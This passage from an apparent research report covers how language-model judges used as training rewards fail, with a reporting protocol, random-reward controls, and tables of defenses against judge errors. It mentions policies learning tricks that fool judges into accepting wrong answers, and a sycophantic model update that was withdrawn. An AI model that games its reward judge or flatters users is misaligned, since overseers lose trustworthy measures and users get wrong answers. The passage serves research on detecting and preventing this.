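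If the developer picks the version with the best audit score out of many, that score will be slightly too high, because part of the version's lead is luck. A final test on new questions corrects for this. Developers should also finish these audits before release, since OpenAI had to withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update after releasing it.

### What researchers should report

Because studies describe their judges so differently, Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol. The table gives its main items.

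| What to report | What it helps to reveal |
|---|---|
| The judge's version and settings, and separately the grader used for the final evaluation | Whether the result depends on a particular judge or grader |
| False-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own answers, at the start and end of training | Whether the judge got worse as the policy changed |
| Results of deliberate attempts to fool the judge | Errors that the policy could learn to trigger |
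| A trusted score alongside the training reward, for both the best and the final version | When the score and the truth diverged |
| Repeated runs and more than one model family | Whether the result was luck or specific to one model |
| Results for each problem and category | Losses that an average hides |
| Runs with random rewards or rewards for format alone | Gains that had nothing to do with the judge |
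| An audit of the answer keys, and the judge's published verdicts | Wrong references and errors that others can check |

The runs with random rewards are important because, without them, a researcher could credit a useless judge with most of a model's improvement. In one experiment in the survey, random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gain largely disappeared on a newer benchmark, and other model families improved little or got worse.

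The protocol does not ask researchers to report errors by severity. A medical developer would need to add this.

### Which combinations have a training result

Gupta and Joshi found no safeguard shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable errors together. Only seven of the 58 studies they surveyed tested a defense against exploitable false positives during training, each with one task or a few models. In one study, researchers retrained a judge to reject known tricks, which prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. But the retrained judges still accepted 9 to 31 percent of wrong answers that used new tricks the researchers found.

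The evidence for combinations is also limited.

| Combination | Used in training? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric score with a penalty for false claims (*Baichuan-M3*) | Yes, medicine | Refuted claims fell from 4.68% to 2.45% |
| Critic that picks claims and a checker that looks them up (Wu and colleagues) | Yes, medical descriptions | False claims per answer fell from 3.38 to 1.67 |
| Two judges, discarding answers on which they disagree (Liu, Harrington and colleagues) | Yes, medicine | HealthBench score of 0.347, compared with 0.338 for the better judge alone |
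| Safety judge that passes uncertain cases to a second judge (Lee and colleagues) | Yes, harmful requests | On Llama, no clear safety gain and more refusals of harmless requests |
| Rule-based checker backed up by a language model (cited by Gupta and Joshi) | Yes, mathematics | Accuracy rose by 2.3 points |
| Panel of judges with a rule-based checker (Ghafouri) | No | Detected 97% of planted errors |

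None of these experiments tested all four steps together. Baichuan's own description of the layered reward for its medical model covers the second step in detail. But Baichuan measured the fall in false claims with a version of the checker it used in training, so an audit by physicians or against a drug reference would be needed to show whether the improvement is real.

Cost is a weak reason to skip the automated tests. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, judging a whole training run with the probability reward cost $1.60 to $2.20, though larger models and longer runs would cost more. Backing up a rule-based checker with a language model added 25.7 percent to training time in the mathematics experiment, while a version that used a small model to check only rejected answers added 6 percent. Having a judge score every rubric criterion in a single call costs less than using a separate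 call for each, but Zhang, Li and colleagues found that it made verdicts less accurate in seven of eight settings and the smaller judge more lenient.

Experts' time is the largest expense. Ten audits of 300 answers each, at five minutes per answer, would take 250 hours. Those 3,000 answers are about 0.03 percent of the 9.2 million that *DeepSeekMath*'s method scores in one pass over its questions. A developer can therefore afford to have experts audit samples of answers during training, but not to have them score every answer.
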